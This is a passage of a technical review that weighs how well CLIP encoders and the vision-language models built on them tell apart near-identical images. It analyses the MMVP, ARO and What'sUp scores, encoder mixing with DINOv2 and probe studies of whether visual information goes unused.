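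MMVP consists of questions, which CLIP can't answer on its own. For CLIP-family models, the team made a companion test, MMVP-VLM, by turning some of the questions into short descriptions and adding a few new ones. It has 15 image pairs for each pattern, 135 in all. Each pair comes with two descriptions, and the model must match both correctly. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the image vectors and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the vectors of their descriptions. The model succeeds if

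$$(x_1 - x_2)\cdot y_1 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (x_1 - x_2)\cdot y_2 < 0$$

CLIP can pass a pair only if both encoders represent the difference. If the image vectors are identical, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero and neither condition holds. If the image vectors differ but the text encoder gives "facing left" and "facing right" almost the same vector, the two products will usually have the same sign. The model then picks the same image for both descriptions and fails the pair. A low score can therefore come from the text encoder, which a VLM like LLaVA discards.

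Guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels scored 19.3%, SigLIP So400m 37.8% and DFN ViT-H 39.3%. The largest model, an EVA-02 with 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 35.6% for SigLIP 2 on the same test. The table gives the number of pairs each model matched, all with 224-pixel input. Guessing would average just under 4 per pattern.

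| Pattern (15 pairs each) | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP So400m | DFN ViT-H | EVA-02 bigE | SigLIP 2 So400m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| State and condition | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Color and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
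| Structure | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total of 135 | 26 | 51 | 53 | 45 | 48 |

No model in the table gets more than 4 of 15 pairs right on any of orientation, presence, position or text. The low text scores are consistent with caption training helping VLMs most at reading text, because that advantage was measured against encoders trained without captions. An encoder can read better than DINOv2 and still misread many signs. The pairs were also selected from CLIP's failures, so they are weak evidence of how well it reads in general.

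The team concluded that larger networks and more training data helped on only two patterns, colour and state, but viewpoint seems to have improved too. Compared with OpenAI's model, SigLIP and DFN both rose from 2 pairs to 8 on viewpoint, and only from 8 to 10 on colour. These models also differ from OpenAI's in training data, and SigLIP in its loss, so their gains don't show the effect of size alone. Two sizes of MetaCLIP, with 428 and 986 million parameters, make a better comparison. The larger one matched 34 pairs and the smaller one 32. The larger one gained one pair on colour and lost one on state.

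Larger input images didn't help either. OpenAI's model matched one more pair at 336 pixels than at 224, SigLIP matched one fewer at its higher resolution, and DFN matched six fewer. Being good at naming objects doesn't guarantee a good score on MMVP-VLM. SigLIP and the 5-billion-parameter EVA-02 both classify 82.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly without extra training, but their MMVP-VLM scores differ by 4.5 points.

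### How far to trust 135 pairs

Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 6.67 points. Someone who guessed on every pair would match 6 or more of the 15 about 15% of the time, so SigLIP's 6 on counting could be luck. The total score is more reliable, but a score near 38% on 135 pairs still has a margin of error of about 8 points. The test therefore can't reliably rank SigLIP, DFN, EVA-02 and SigLIP 2, but it supports the broader finding that all of them fail on most of the pairs.

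OpenAI's model is also at a disadvantage because the team used CLIP ViT-L/14 to find the pairs. The team kept a pair only if that model gave the two images nearly the same vector, and didn't apply this filter to the other models. Some of the improvement from 19.3% to 37.8% may therefore reflect how the team chose the pairs.

Repeated runs agree closely. Wang, Yang and colleagues got 18.5% for the OpenAI model, one fewer correct pair than the original run. Li and colleagues got 20.7% for the 336-pixel version, one more correct pair than the original.

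The SigLIP 2 result is less certain because it comes from one group's run. SigLIP 2 scored the same 35.6% at 384 pixels, which would mean that its additional training tasks, some of them meant to improve local detail, brought no gain over the original SigLIP. But in the same group's tests, SigLIP 2 also scored only about 50% on SugarCrepe, which pairs each image with one correct and one altered caption, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's older model scored 75.6% on SugarCrepe in the group's run, and Li and colleagues measured 85.2% for the original SigLIP. The group may have run SigLIP 2 in a way that put it at a disadvantage, perhaps on MMVP-VLM too.

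Even so, nothing published by 2026 suggests that the CLIP family has overcome these failures. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) compares several methods of retraining finished encoders to raise their MMVP-VLM scores, and the best score is 43.0%. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) reports 61.5% for a different kind of model, AGFF-Embed, which uses a multimodal language model to turn images and texts into vectors. Comparing vectors can therefore work on many of these pairs if a stronger model produces the vectors, though AGFF-Embed still fails on more than a third of the pairs.

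### Captions as bags of words

Before the search for CLIP-blind pairs, researchers had found a related weakness by changing the captions instead of the images. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP and three other models are sensitive to who does what to whom. A bag of words keeps the words of a sentence but drops their order, so it is the same for "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

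The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) test has more than 50,000 cases. In the relation part, the model sees an image and chooses between a correct caption and one with the two objects swapped. In the attribution part, the objects' properties are swapped instead, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 56% of cases with spatial relations, 61% with verbs and 62% with attributes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

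Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why earlier tests had missed this. The usual test was retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for an image in a large collection, or the right image for a caption. The researchers repeated this test on two standard collections of 5,000 and 1,000 images after shuffling the words in the captions, and most models did only slightly worse. The same happened when they left the captions alone but cut each image into strips or nine squares and rearranged the pieces at random. Models can evidently find most captions in these collections just from which objects are present.

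CLIP's training is a retrieval task within each batch, so the same shortcut should work there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that this is why CLIP doesn't learn word order or the relations between objects, and the arithmetic of the four-image batch is consistent with their hypothesis. As a remedy, they trained CLIP further on batches that deliberately included very similar images and captions with reordered words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, compared with 59% and 63% for the original.

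That gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can do well on ARO without seeing the image. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports results for a text decoder that received zeros in place of image features. By choosing the more likely sentence, it scored 86% on relations and 84% on attributes, ahead of NegCLIP on both. The blind baseline in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) scored 71% on relations and 82% on attributes. NegCLIP may mostly have learned which word orders are normal, for example that horses eat grass and not the reverse.

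CLIP scored low on ARO even though this flaw gave it a clue to the right captions, which it barely used. The low scores therefore suggest that the text encoder gives a caption and its swapped version nearly the same vector, but they don't show what the image encoder recorded. "Bag of words" is a little too strong even as a description of how CLIP handles captions. In ARO's order test, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing gives 20%. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* reports that a small CLIP model scored 59% on one collection and 47% on the other, so CLIP does register some word order.

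SugarCrepe uses more plausible wrong captions than ARO, so the right caption is harder to guess from the text alone. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* lists CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe as 94% for the easiest kind of change and 60% for the hardest. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to the comparison between image and text. On this view, each encoder's vectors do distinguish which property belongs to which object, but CLIP doesn't use that information when it compares an image vector with a text vector.

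### Left and right

Testing whether a model can tell left from right avoids the problem of implausible captions, because a dog is as likely to be on one side of a table as the other. What'sUp is a set of photographs that are nearly identical except for where one object is relative to another. Li and colleagues used it to test CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels.

| What'sUp photographs | Single photographs right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
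|---|---|---|
| Left or right, set A | 49.0 | 1.9 |
| On or under, set A | 61.7 | 23.3 |
| Left or right, set B | 54.9 | 10.8 |
| In front or behind, set B | 51.5 | 7.8 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |

In the first row, the model got 49.0% of single photographs right but only 1.9% of pairs, so it must have chosen the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of the pairs. The object's position hardly ever determines whether the model chooses "left of" or "right of". SigLIP and an EVA-CLIP model did no better on these photographs, with 1.9% and 1.0% of pairs right.

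Further training with near-identical wrong captions did not help the models distinguish spatial relations. Li and colleagues trained all three models on LLaVA-1.5's data, adding wrong captions that replaced phrases such as "on the left" with "on the right". CLIP's pair accuracy fell from 1.9% to 1.0%, and SigLIP's fell to zero. They kept the image encoders frozen, which limits what the models could learn, but unfreezing SigLIP's encoder didn't help either. Other researchers had earlier tried a much larger set of web captions containing prepositions, also without success.

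So the scarcity of near-twins can't be the whole explanation, at least for models that have already finished their main training. The further training may have been too short to undo what they learned from hundreds of millions of captions, or a single summary vector may store positions poorly. The image encoder does preserve the difference between left and right, since LLaVA-1.5 uses the same frozen encoder and tells them apart in most of these photographs.

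## Do models built on CLIP make the same mistakes when they answer questions?

Vision-language models (VLMs) built on CLIP only partly share its mistakes. They do badly on questions about the image pairs that CLIP confuses, and adding a second encoder raises their scores. But better training raised the scores even more without changing the encoder, and VLMs that share a CLIP encoder can fail at quite different tasks.

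*Eyes Wide Shut?* is the main source of evidence that CLIP's flaws reach VLMs' answers. It reports low VLM scores on the MMVP test, a correlation between CLIP's weak points and those of VLMs, and a gain from adding DINOv2 to the encoder.

### Scores on the MMVP test

In MMVP, a model answers the same question about both images in a CLIP-blind pair, for example whether a butterfly's wings are closer to being open or closed. The score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which both answers are correct. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction in VLMs, notes that this design keeps a model from succeeding by guessing from the wording. In the original evaluation, each question had its own conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

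The original scores are for models from late 2023. Only GPT-4V, which got 38.7% of pairs right, and Gemini beat the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Bard scored below it. The volunteers answered 95.7% of individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91.4% of pairs right, more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

The models that scored below guessing did so by very different margins. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, or 37 of 150 pairs, while guessing would average 37.5. The first LLaVA got only about 9 pairs right, too few for random guessing, so it probably gave the same answer to both images most of the time.

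Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, report that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 61.7% of single questions and 25.3% of pairs correctly, or 185 questions and 38 pairs. It must therefore have got exactly one answer right in 109 pairs and neither right in 3. The two images in a pair call for opposite answers, so getting one right means the model gave the same answer for both. In the 41 pairs where it gave different answers, it got both right 38 times, so its usual mistake is to repeat an answer rather than swap the two. This would happen if the encoder gave both images the same vectors, but also if the language model made too little use of the differences between their vectors.

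The MMVP team tried to rule out the language model as the cause of the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two answer options, and 37.3% when they replaced the labels "(a)" and "(b)" with numbers. They concluded that the fault lies in vision. The stable scores show that the format of the options matters little, but a language model that makes poor use of the image could score just as steadily. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which encoder GPT-4V uses.

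### How later models score

Researchers were still using MMVP in 2026. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* applies it to Qwen3-VL models with up to 235 billion parameters, and *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses it as one of its tests.

Zhang tested six open models on single questions, where guessing gets 50% right. The number of questions varies because he left out replies his software couldn't extract an answer from.

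| Model | Image encoder | Questions scored | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | SigLIP | 300 | 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenAI CLIP | 280 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen's own | 300 | 55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | OpenAI CLIP, trained further | 300 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-ViT | 268 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen's own | 294 | 75 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B clearly does better than the models of 2023. Even if all six of its unscored answers were wrong, it got at least 46% of pairs right, compared with 38.7% for GPT-4V. Several of the smaller models still score close to chance. The two Qwen2.5-VL models have encoders of the same design and size, but their scores differ by 20 points, which suggests that the language model has a large effect, though the encoders' weights may differ too.

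Scores from different groups aren't directly comparable. Zhang's 53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B is almost 9 points below what Li and colleagues found for the same model. Li and colleagues had corrected some mislabelled images in the test, and the two groups may also have worded the instructions or extracted answers differently.

### Do VLMs find the same patterns hard?

The MMVP team sorted the questions into the nine patterns described earlier, such as orientation, counting and colour, and compared each VLM's score on every pattern with CLIP's. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which openly use CLIP-family encoders, both had scores that correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. The team took this as a sign that CLIP passes its weaknesses on to the VLMs.

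Nine points are very few for such a comparison. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points at

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r = 0.7$ and $n = 9$, artanh($r$) is 0.87 and the margin is 0.80. Converting the limits back gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong. The table applies the same formula to the five correlations in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

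| Model | Correlation with CLIP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Bard | 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 |

Only LLaVA-1.5's correlation is clearly well above zero. The formula also treats the score on each pattern as exact, although CLIP's scores come from just 15 pairs per pattern. OpenAI's two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 show how unstable such scores are. The version for 224-pixel images matched 8 colour pairs and 2 viewpoint pairs, while the one for 336-pixel images matched 3 and 5. Across all nine patterns, the correlation between the two versions' scores is only 0.21.

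A high correlation doesn't require shared weights either. SigLIP and DFN have separately trained weights, but their scores on the nine patterns correlate at 0.89, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5's do with CLIP's. The two encoders may have similar weaknesses because both learned from captions, or some patterns may be hard for almost any model. Bard and Gemini fit either explanation, since Google hasn't said what encoders they use. Separating the explanations would require testing VLMs known to have no caption-trained encoder. If their scores followed CLIP's as closely, CLIP couldn't be the reason for the correlation.

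Every MMVP question concerns a pair of images that CLIP confuses, and the study has no matching set of equally simple questions about pairs that CLIP separates. VLMs could therefore do badly on MMVP because of CLIP's confusion or because they struggle with small details in general. The scores also don't measure what share of a VLM's errors on ordinary photographs comes from its encoder.

### Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA

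Changing the encoder and retraining the VLM is a more direct test than comparing patterns. The MMVP team did this with Mixture-of-Features, a method that combines CLIP with DINOv2. In its simplest form, it adds the two encoders' vectors for each patch $k$ in fixed proportions:

$$z_k = \alpha\, z_k^{\text{CLIP}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_k^{\text{DINOv2}}$$

The mixed vectors then go through the connector as usual. The team trained the original LLaVA with seven mixtures, keeping the other settings the same. They measured pair accuracy on MMVP and used LLaVA's own benchmark to test how well the model followed instructions.

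| Share of DINOv2 (%) | MMVP pairs right (%) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 68.5 |

With 75% DINOv2 in its visual input, LLaVA got about 20 more pairs right than with CLIP alone, a gain too large to be luck. The team changed only the visual input and retrained in the same way, so this is good evidence that the choice of encoder affects the answers. The instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8, which fits the earlier finding that a lightly trained VLM has more trouble using vectors with no link to words.

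The test favored DINOv2 because the team kept only pairs that DINOv2 separates clearly. Even so, LLaVA with DINOv2 as its only image encoder got 13.4% of pairs right, about half the rate expected from guessing. The rest of the model often answered incorrectly even when the image vectors were clearly different.

The team's second method avoids the loss in instruction following. Each encoder has its own connector, and the program alternates between the two sets of converted vectors, keeping their order in the image. The language model receives both descriptions of every patch instead of a blend, but this doubles the number of image tokens.

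| Model and encoder | Image size (pixels) | Image tokens | MMVP pairs right (%) | Instruction-following score | Is the object there? (POPE, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 224 | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA, CLIP | 336 | 576 | 6.0 | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA, CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | 336 | 576 | 24.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 | 512 | 28.0 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
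| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and DINOv2 | 336 | 1,152 | 31.3 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

In the first LLaVA, the combination raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% and slightly improved instruction following. The extra tokens alone can't explain the higher score, because giving CLIP larger images also more than doubled the number of tokens but raised the score by only half a point.

MAE, another encoder trained without captions, helps as well. It learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. When the team repeated the LLaVA-1.5 experiment at 224 pixels with MAE, the model answered 27.3% of the pairs correctly, one pair fewer than with DINOv2. MAE wasn't used to choose the test images, as DINOv2 was, so the benefit of a second encoder doesn't come entirely from the advantage that selection gave DINOv2.

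### Why LLaVA-1.5 gained less

LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 24.7% to 28.0% with the second encoder, a gain of five pairs, but the combination ran at 224 pixels and CLIP alone at 336. With both at 336 pixels, the combination scored 31.3%, a fairer gain of 6.6 points, or ten pairs. That is still smaller than the first LLaVA's gain of 11.2 points at 224 pixels. A gain of ten pairs is statistically significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 26 pairs in total changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

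The most likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5's training had already fixed many of the errors. With 336-pixel CLIP as the only encoder, the first LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. This 18.7-point gain is larger than any gain from DINOv2. Besides its two-layer connector, LLaVA-1.5 had a newer release of Vicuna and about four times as many examples in the second training stage as the first LLaVA, which had 158,000. Many of the added examples came from visual question answering datasets.

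The POPE results suggest that the first LLaVA had trouble with short, factual questions in general. It scored about 50%, the same as a model that says "yes" to everything, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.9% with the same encoder. Some of the first LLaVA's failures on MMVP may therefore have had little to do with what CLIP encoded. But adding DINOv2 to the first LLaVA hardly changed its POPE score, so the second encoder seems to have helped with the visual details that MMVP tests rather than with short, factual questions in general.

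No experiment has isolated the reason for the smaller gain. The team didn't train LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP alone at 224 pixels, and they didn't change its training data, connector and language model one at a time.

Adding the second encoder also lowered some of LLaVA-1.5's scores. At 336 pixels, its accuracy at reading text in photographs (TextVQA) fell from 61.3% to 58.7%, and its score on the general test MMBench fell from 67.7% to 65.4%. Its instruction-following score fell by about 3 points. Interleaving the tokens therefore reduced the trade-off between visual detail and other abilities but did not remove it.

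### A gain from decoding alone

Li and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMVP without retraining anything. They changed only decoding, the step that turns the language model's probabilities into words, using an existing method called M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding). For each possible next token, the model computes the logarithm of its probability with the image, $\ell_c$, and without the image, $\ell_u$. If the model isn't already confident, the program chooses the token with the highest value of

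$$\ell_c + (e^{\lambda t}-1)(\ell_c-\ell_u)$$

where $t$ is the position in the answer and $\lambda$ was 0.15. The second term favours words that the image makes more likely and penalizes words that the model would produce anyway. It has a weight of 0.16 at the first token and 3.5 at the tenth, which counteracts a tendency to rely less on the image as the answer gets longer. The correction applies only when the most likely token has a probability below 0.6.

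Pair accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.3% (from 38 fully correct pairs to 47), and accuracy on single questions rose from 61.7% to 64.3%. The model gave both images in a pair the same answer 99 times, down from 109. The new pair accuracy equals that of LLaVA-1.5-13B with DINOv2 at 336 pixels, but the two results come from models of different sizes and slightly different versions of the test.

Since the encoder and its output stayed the same, at least some of the original errors must have come from how the model used the visual information. The gain was only nine pairs, though, and the model still failed on 103. The gain is also consistent with the DINOv2 result, because either a better encoder or better use of its output can raise the score.

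### Comparing errors pair by pair

Li and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with the CLIP model it contains by rewriting MMVP's questions as captions that CLIP can match to images. CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5-7B got 25.3%. These scores don't show exactly how many failures the two models share, but LLaVA-1.5 must have been right on at least 17 pairs where CLIP was wrong. It therefore doesn't simply repeat CLIP's mistakes, some of which may come from CLIP's text encoder.

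LLaVA-1.5 also makes mistakes that CLIP avoids. On COCO-Counterfactuals, another test with pairs of similar images, CLIP got 87.7% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5-7B got 57.9%, so CLIP was right where LLaVA-1.5 was wrong on at least 29.8% of pairs. CLIP may have had an advantage, because the test was built using CLIP's vectors. On EqBen-mini, a third test of this kind, CLIP scored 40.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 32.9%.

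VLMs that share a frozen CLIP encoder can also differ greatly from each other. Li and colleagues tested three such models on the What'sUp photographs. These are their pair accuracies on two of the tasks:

| Model | On or under (% of pairs) | In front or behind (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.2 | 97.1 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 70.9 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 20.4 | 41.2 |
| CLIP alone | 23.3 | 7.8 |
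| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Phi-3-V is the best of the three models at telling "on" from "under" but the worst at telling "in front" from "behind". If the shared encoder determined the errors, all three would do poorly on the same task. Some of the variation comes from the wording of the instructions, which is also a cause outside the encoder. Wording affected scores so much that the researchers tried several versions for Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V and kept the best.

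What is still missing is the reverse experiment, in which researchers change only the encoder and check whether the VLMs fail on different questions. The encoder comparisons in *Cambrian-1* and by Yang and colleagues varied the encoder but compared average scores, which can't reveal shared errors. A suitable measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because two VLMs that each get a random 25% of pairs right would already have the same result, right or wrong, on 62.5% of them. If they had the same result on 80%, kappa would be 0.47. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a multilingual test of fine visual detail, uses kappa to compare both languages and models. Applied to VLMs that are identical except for the encoder, it could show how much a shared encoder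 makes their errors coincide.

Zhang comes closest to such a comparison, but he measured sensitivity to the image instead of errors. For each question, he blurred the part of the image that the question is about and recorded how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. He then ranked the questions by this change for each of the six models and compared the rankings. On MMVP, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.34. Across MMVP and two other tests, the average was 0.51 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families.

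Zhang attributes the agreement between families to contrastive training, which he says all six encoders share. But he tested no model with a different kind of encoder, so the agreement could also come from the questions, some of which may depend less on the blurred area for any model. The higher correlation within families isn't clear evidence that the encoder is responsible either, because related models have much else in common. Low sensitivity to blurring also didn't predict mistakes on MMVP. On average, the models made about as many errors on the fifth of questions where blurring had the least effect as on the fifth where it had the most. These correlations therefore don't show that the models get the same questions wrong.

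## Is the visual information missing, or does the language model fail to use it?

Both happen, but in the cases researchers have checked most closely, the visual information usually reaches the language model, which then fails to use it. Vision-language models (VLMs) built on a frozen CLIP encoder can tell left from right in photographs that CLIP itself can't match to captions. Simple classifiers can also read facts from the encoder's vectors that the whole VLM gets wrong. By the best estimates, 70% to 84% of errors on questions about colour, material and shape come from poor use of the image. Those estimates don't cover orientation, counting or position, where CLIP is weaker, and on some tasks CLIP's vectors do contain less information than those of other encoders.

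### What no language model can recover

Suppose a photograph of a dog facing left and one of the same dog facing right produce exactly the same patch tokens. The language model then receives the same input both times and has no way to know which photograph it came from. Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let $S$ be a fact about the scene, such as the dog's direction, $Z$ the encoder's output and $A$ the VLM's answer. If the answer depends on the image only through $Z$, then

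$$I(S;A) \le I(S;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In plain terms, later processing can preserve or lose information about the picture but can't add any. A larger language model or a longer chain of reasoning doesn't change this. Only a new look at the picture can, for example when a program enlarges part of it and runs the encoder again.

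The language model can still guess from prior knowledge, but pair accuracy exposes this. If the encoder gives both images in a pair the same vectors, and the model answers "left" with probability $p$ each time, it gets both right with probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A pair accuracy well above 25% shows that the encoder kept at least part of the difference between the two images. A low pair accuracy could mean either that the encoder lost the difference or that the language model failed to use it.

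The encoder's output is large enough to hold all the information in the resized image. CLIP ViT-L/14 converts each patch's 588 numbers into 1,024, so the patch tokens for a 336 × 336 pixel image contain about 590,000 numbers, compared with 339,000 in the image itself. Which details the tokens retain depends on training. Shrinking a large photograph to 336 × 336 pixels also removes some detail before the encoder processes it.

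An encoder can also preserve information in a form that is useless in practice. A program that rearranges the pixels of every image by one fixed, secret rule loses no information, but an ordinary VLM couldn't answer questions about the result. The inequality therefore limits how much information a language model could extract from the vectors, but the model may extract far less.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) divides VLM errors into representation failures, where the model's internal vectors lack the visual evidence for the correct answer, and utilization failures, where the vectors contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully. Either failure could lead a VLM to call a red traffic light green, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which occurred. A better encoder would help with representation failures, and a language model that makes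 better use of the vectors would help with utilization failures.

### The same encoder on left and right

The clearest evidence that CLIP's patch tokens contain more information than CLIP's own matching reveals comes from What'sUp, a set of nearly identical photographs in which only an object's position changes. Li and colleagues tested CLIP and three VLMs that use the same CLIP encoder, with frozen weights, on these photographs. CLIP chose between captions by cosine similarity. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had the VLMs score captions too, by asking each one whether the figure showed a given caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

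| Model | Left or right, set A (% of pairs) | On or under, set A (% of pairs) | Left or right, set B (% of pairs) | In front or behind, set B (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 95.1 | 58.3 | 100 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 96.1 | 64.1 | 100 | 47.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

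The percentages imply about 100 pairs per task. On the left-and-right task in set A, CLIP matched 2 pairs and LLaVA-1.5 matched 96. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't score that high if the encoder had lost the object's position, so the patch tokens must contain that position.

The scores for the other two tasks are lower, but they depend heavily on the wording of the questions. When Li and colleagues reworded the questions in their other study, LLaVA-1.5 got 97.1% of the front-or-behind pairs right instead of 52.9%. A low score from one VLM with one wording is therefore poor evidence that the encoder lost visual information.

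The results also give a rough upper limit on how often the encoder erased the relevant difference between images in MMVP, the test built from image pairs that CLIP confuses. LLaMA-3-V matched 50.0% of these pairs with the yes-or-no method. If the encoder erased the difference in a share $r$ of the pairs, and the VLM got a quarter of those right by luck, its score could be at most $1 - 0.75r$. A score of 50% therefore means that $r$ is at most about 67%, so in at least a third of the pairs, the frozen encoder preserved a difference that a language model could read. The remaining failures could come from either the encoder or the language model.

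### Why CLIP can't use what its encoder keeps

CLIP compares captions with its summary token, while the VLMs receive all 576 patch tokens. To test how much this difference matters, Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model received only the summary token, and a normal version for comparison. They trained both with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights. This may be why the normal version scored below the published LLaVA-1.5 at telling left from right.

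| Task | All patch tokens (% of pairs) | Summary token only (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, set A | 68.9 | 8.7 |
| On or under, set A | 52.4 | 8.7 |
| Left or right, set B | 78.4 | 4.9 |
| In front or behind, set B | 72.5 | 12.7 |

With the summary token alone, the model got between 44% and 54% of single photographs right, which is about chance. A language model and LLaVA's training data evidently don't help much if the model sees only CLIP's summary. The summary token may still contain some information about position, since the restricted model also had only one image vector to work with instead of 576, and longer training might have extracted more.

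Giving CLIP access to its own patch tokens helped only a little. The researchers kept the model frozen and added small trained layers that weighted each patch by its similarity to the caption. This raised pair accuracy on left and right in set A from 1.9% to 9.7%. Marking each patch's place in the grid, as the VLMs' language models do, raised it to 22.3%, still below the score expected from guessing. When they also replaced CLIP's text encoder with one made from the language model Llama 3, accuracy fell to 10.7%.

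A model therefore needs the right vectors, a good grasp of language, and a way to combine the patches with each other and with the text. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model combines them in every layer, and Li and colleagues found that processing the question together with the image gives more weight to the relevant patches. Generating text isn't essential, because VLMs still outperformed CLIP after Li and colleagues converted them to compare images and captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does.

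A failure of CLIP's own matching, whether on CLIP-blind pairs or in MMVP-VLM, therefore doesn't prove that its patch tokens lack the information.

### Reading the encoder's vectors directly

Comparing a linear probe on the encoder's vectors with the VLM's answers can also separate the two failures. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on two tasks from BlindTest, its set of very simple drawings. In one, the model must decide whether two filled circles overlap or touch. In the other, it must count how often two bent lines cross (0, 1 or 2 times).

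They tested Phi-3.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP. They averaged each image's patch vectors into one vector and trained linear classifiers on these averages. They used 8,880 drawings to train the circle classifiers and 4,410 to train the line classifiers, then tested both on new drawings. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate on both tasks with CLIP's vectors and made no mistakes with SigLIP's.

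The complete VLMs did far worse, answering 33% and 38% of the line questions correctly (chance is 33%) and 73% and 84% of the circle questions (chance is 50%). The probe still scored above 99.5% when placed after the connector, so the information reached the language model's input.

The VLMs probably understood the tasks, because most models in the wider study did much better when the researchers moved shapes or letters further apart. Language model size also mattered. When asked which letter of a word had a red circle around it, the largest LLaVA-OneVision (72 billion parameters) did substantially better than the smallest (0.5 billion). Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that both use the same SigLIP encoder.

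The same researchers suggest that VLMs fail on such drawings because the encoder extracts its features before the model processes the question. Their probe results count against this explanation for the circles and lines, because the encoder's features contained the information the classifiers needed even though the encoder extracted them without the question.

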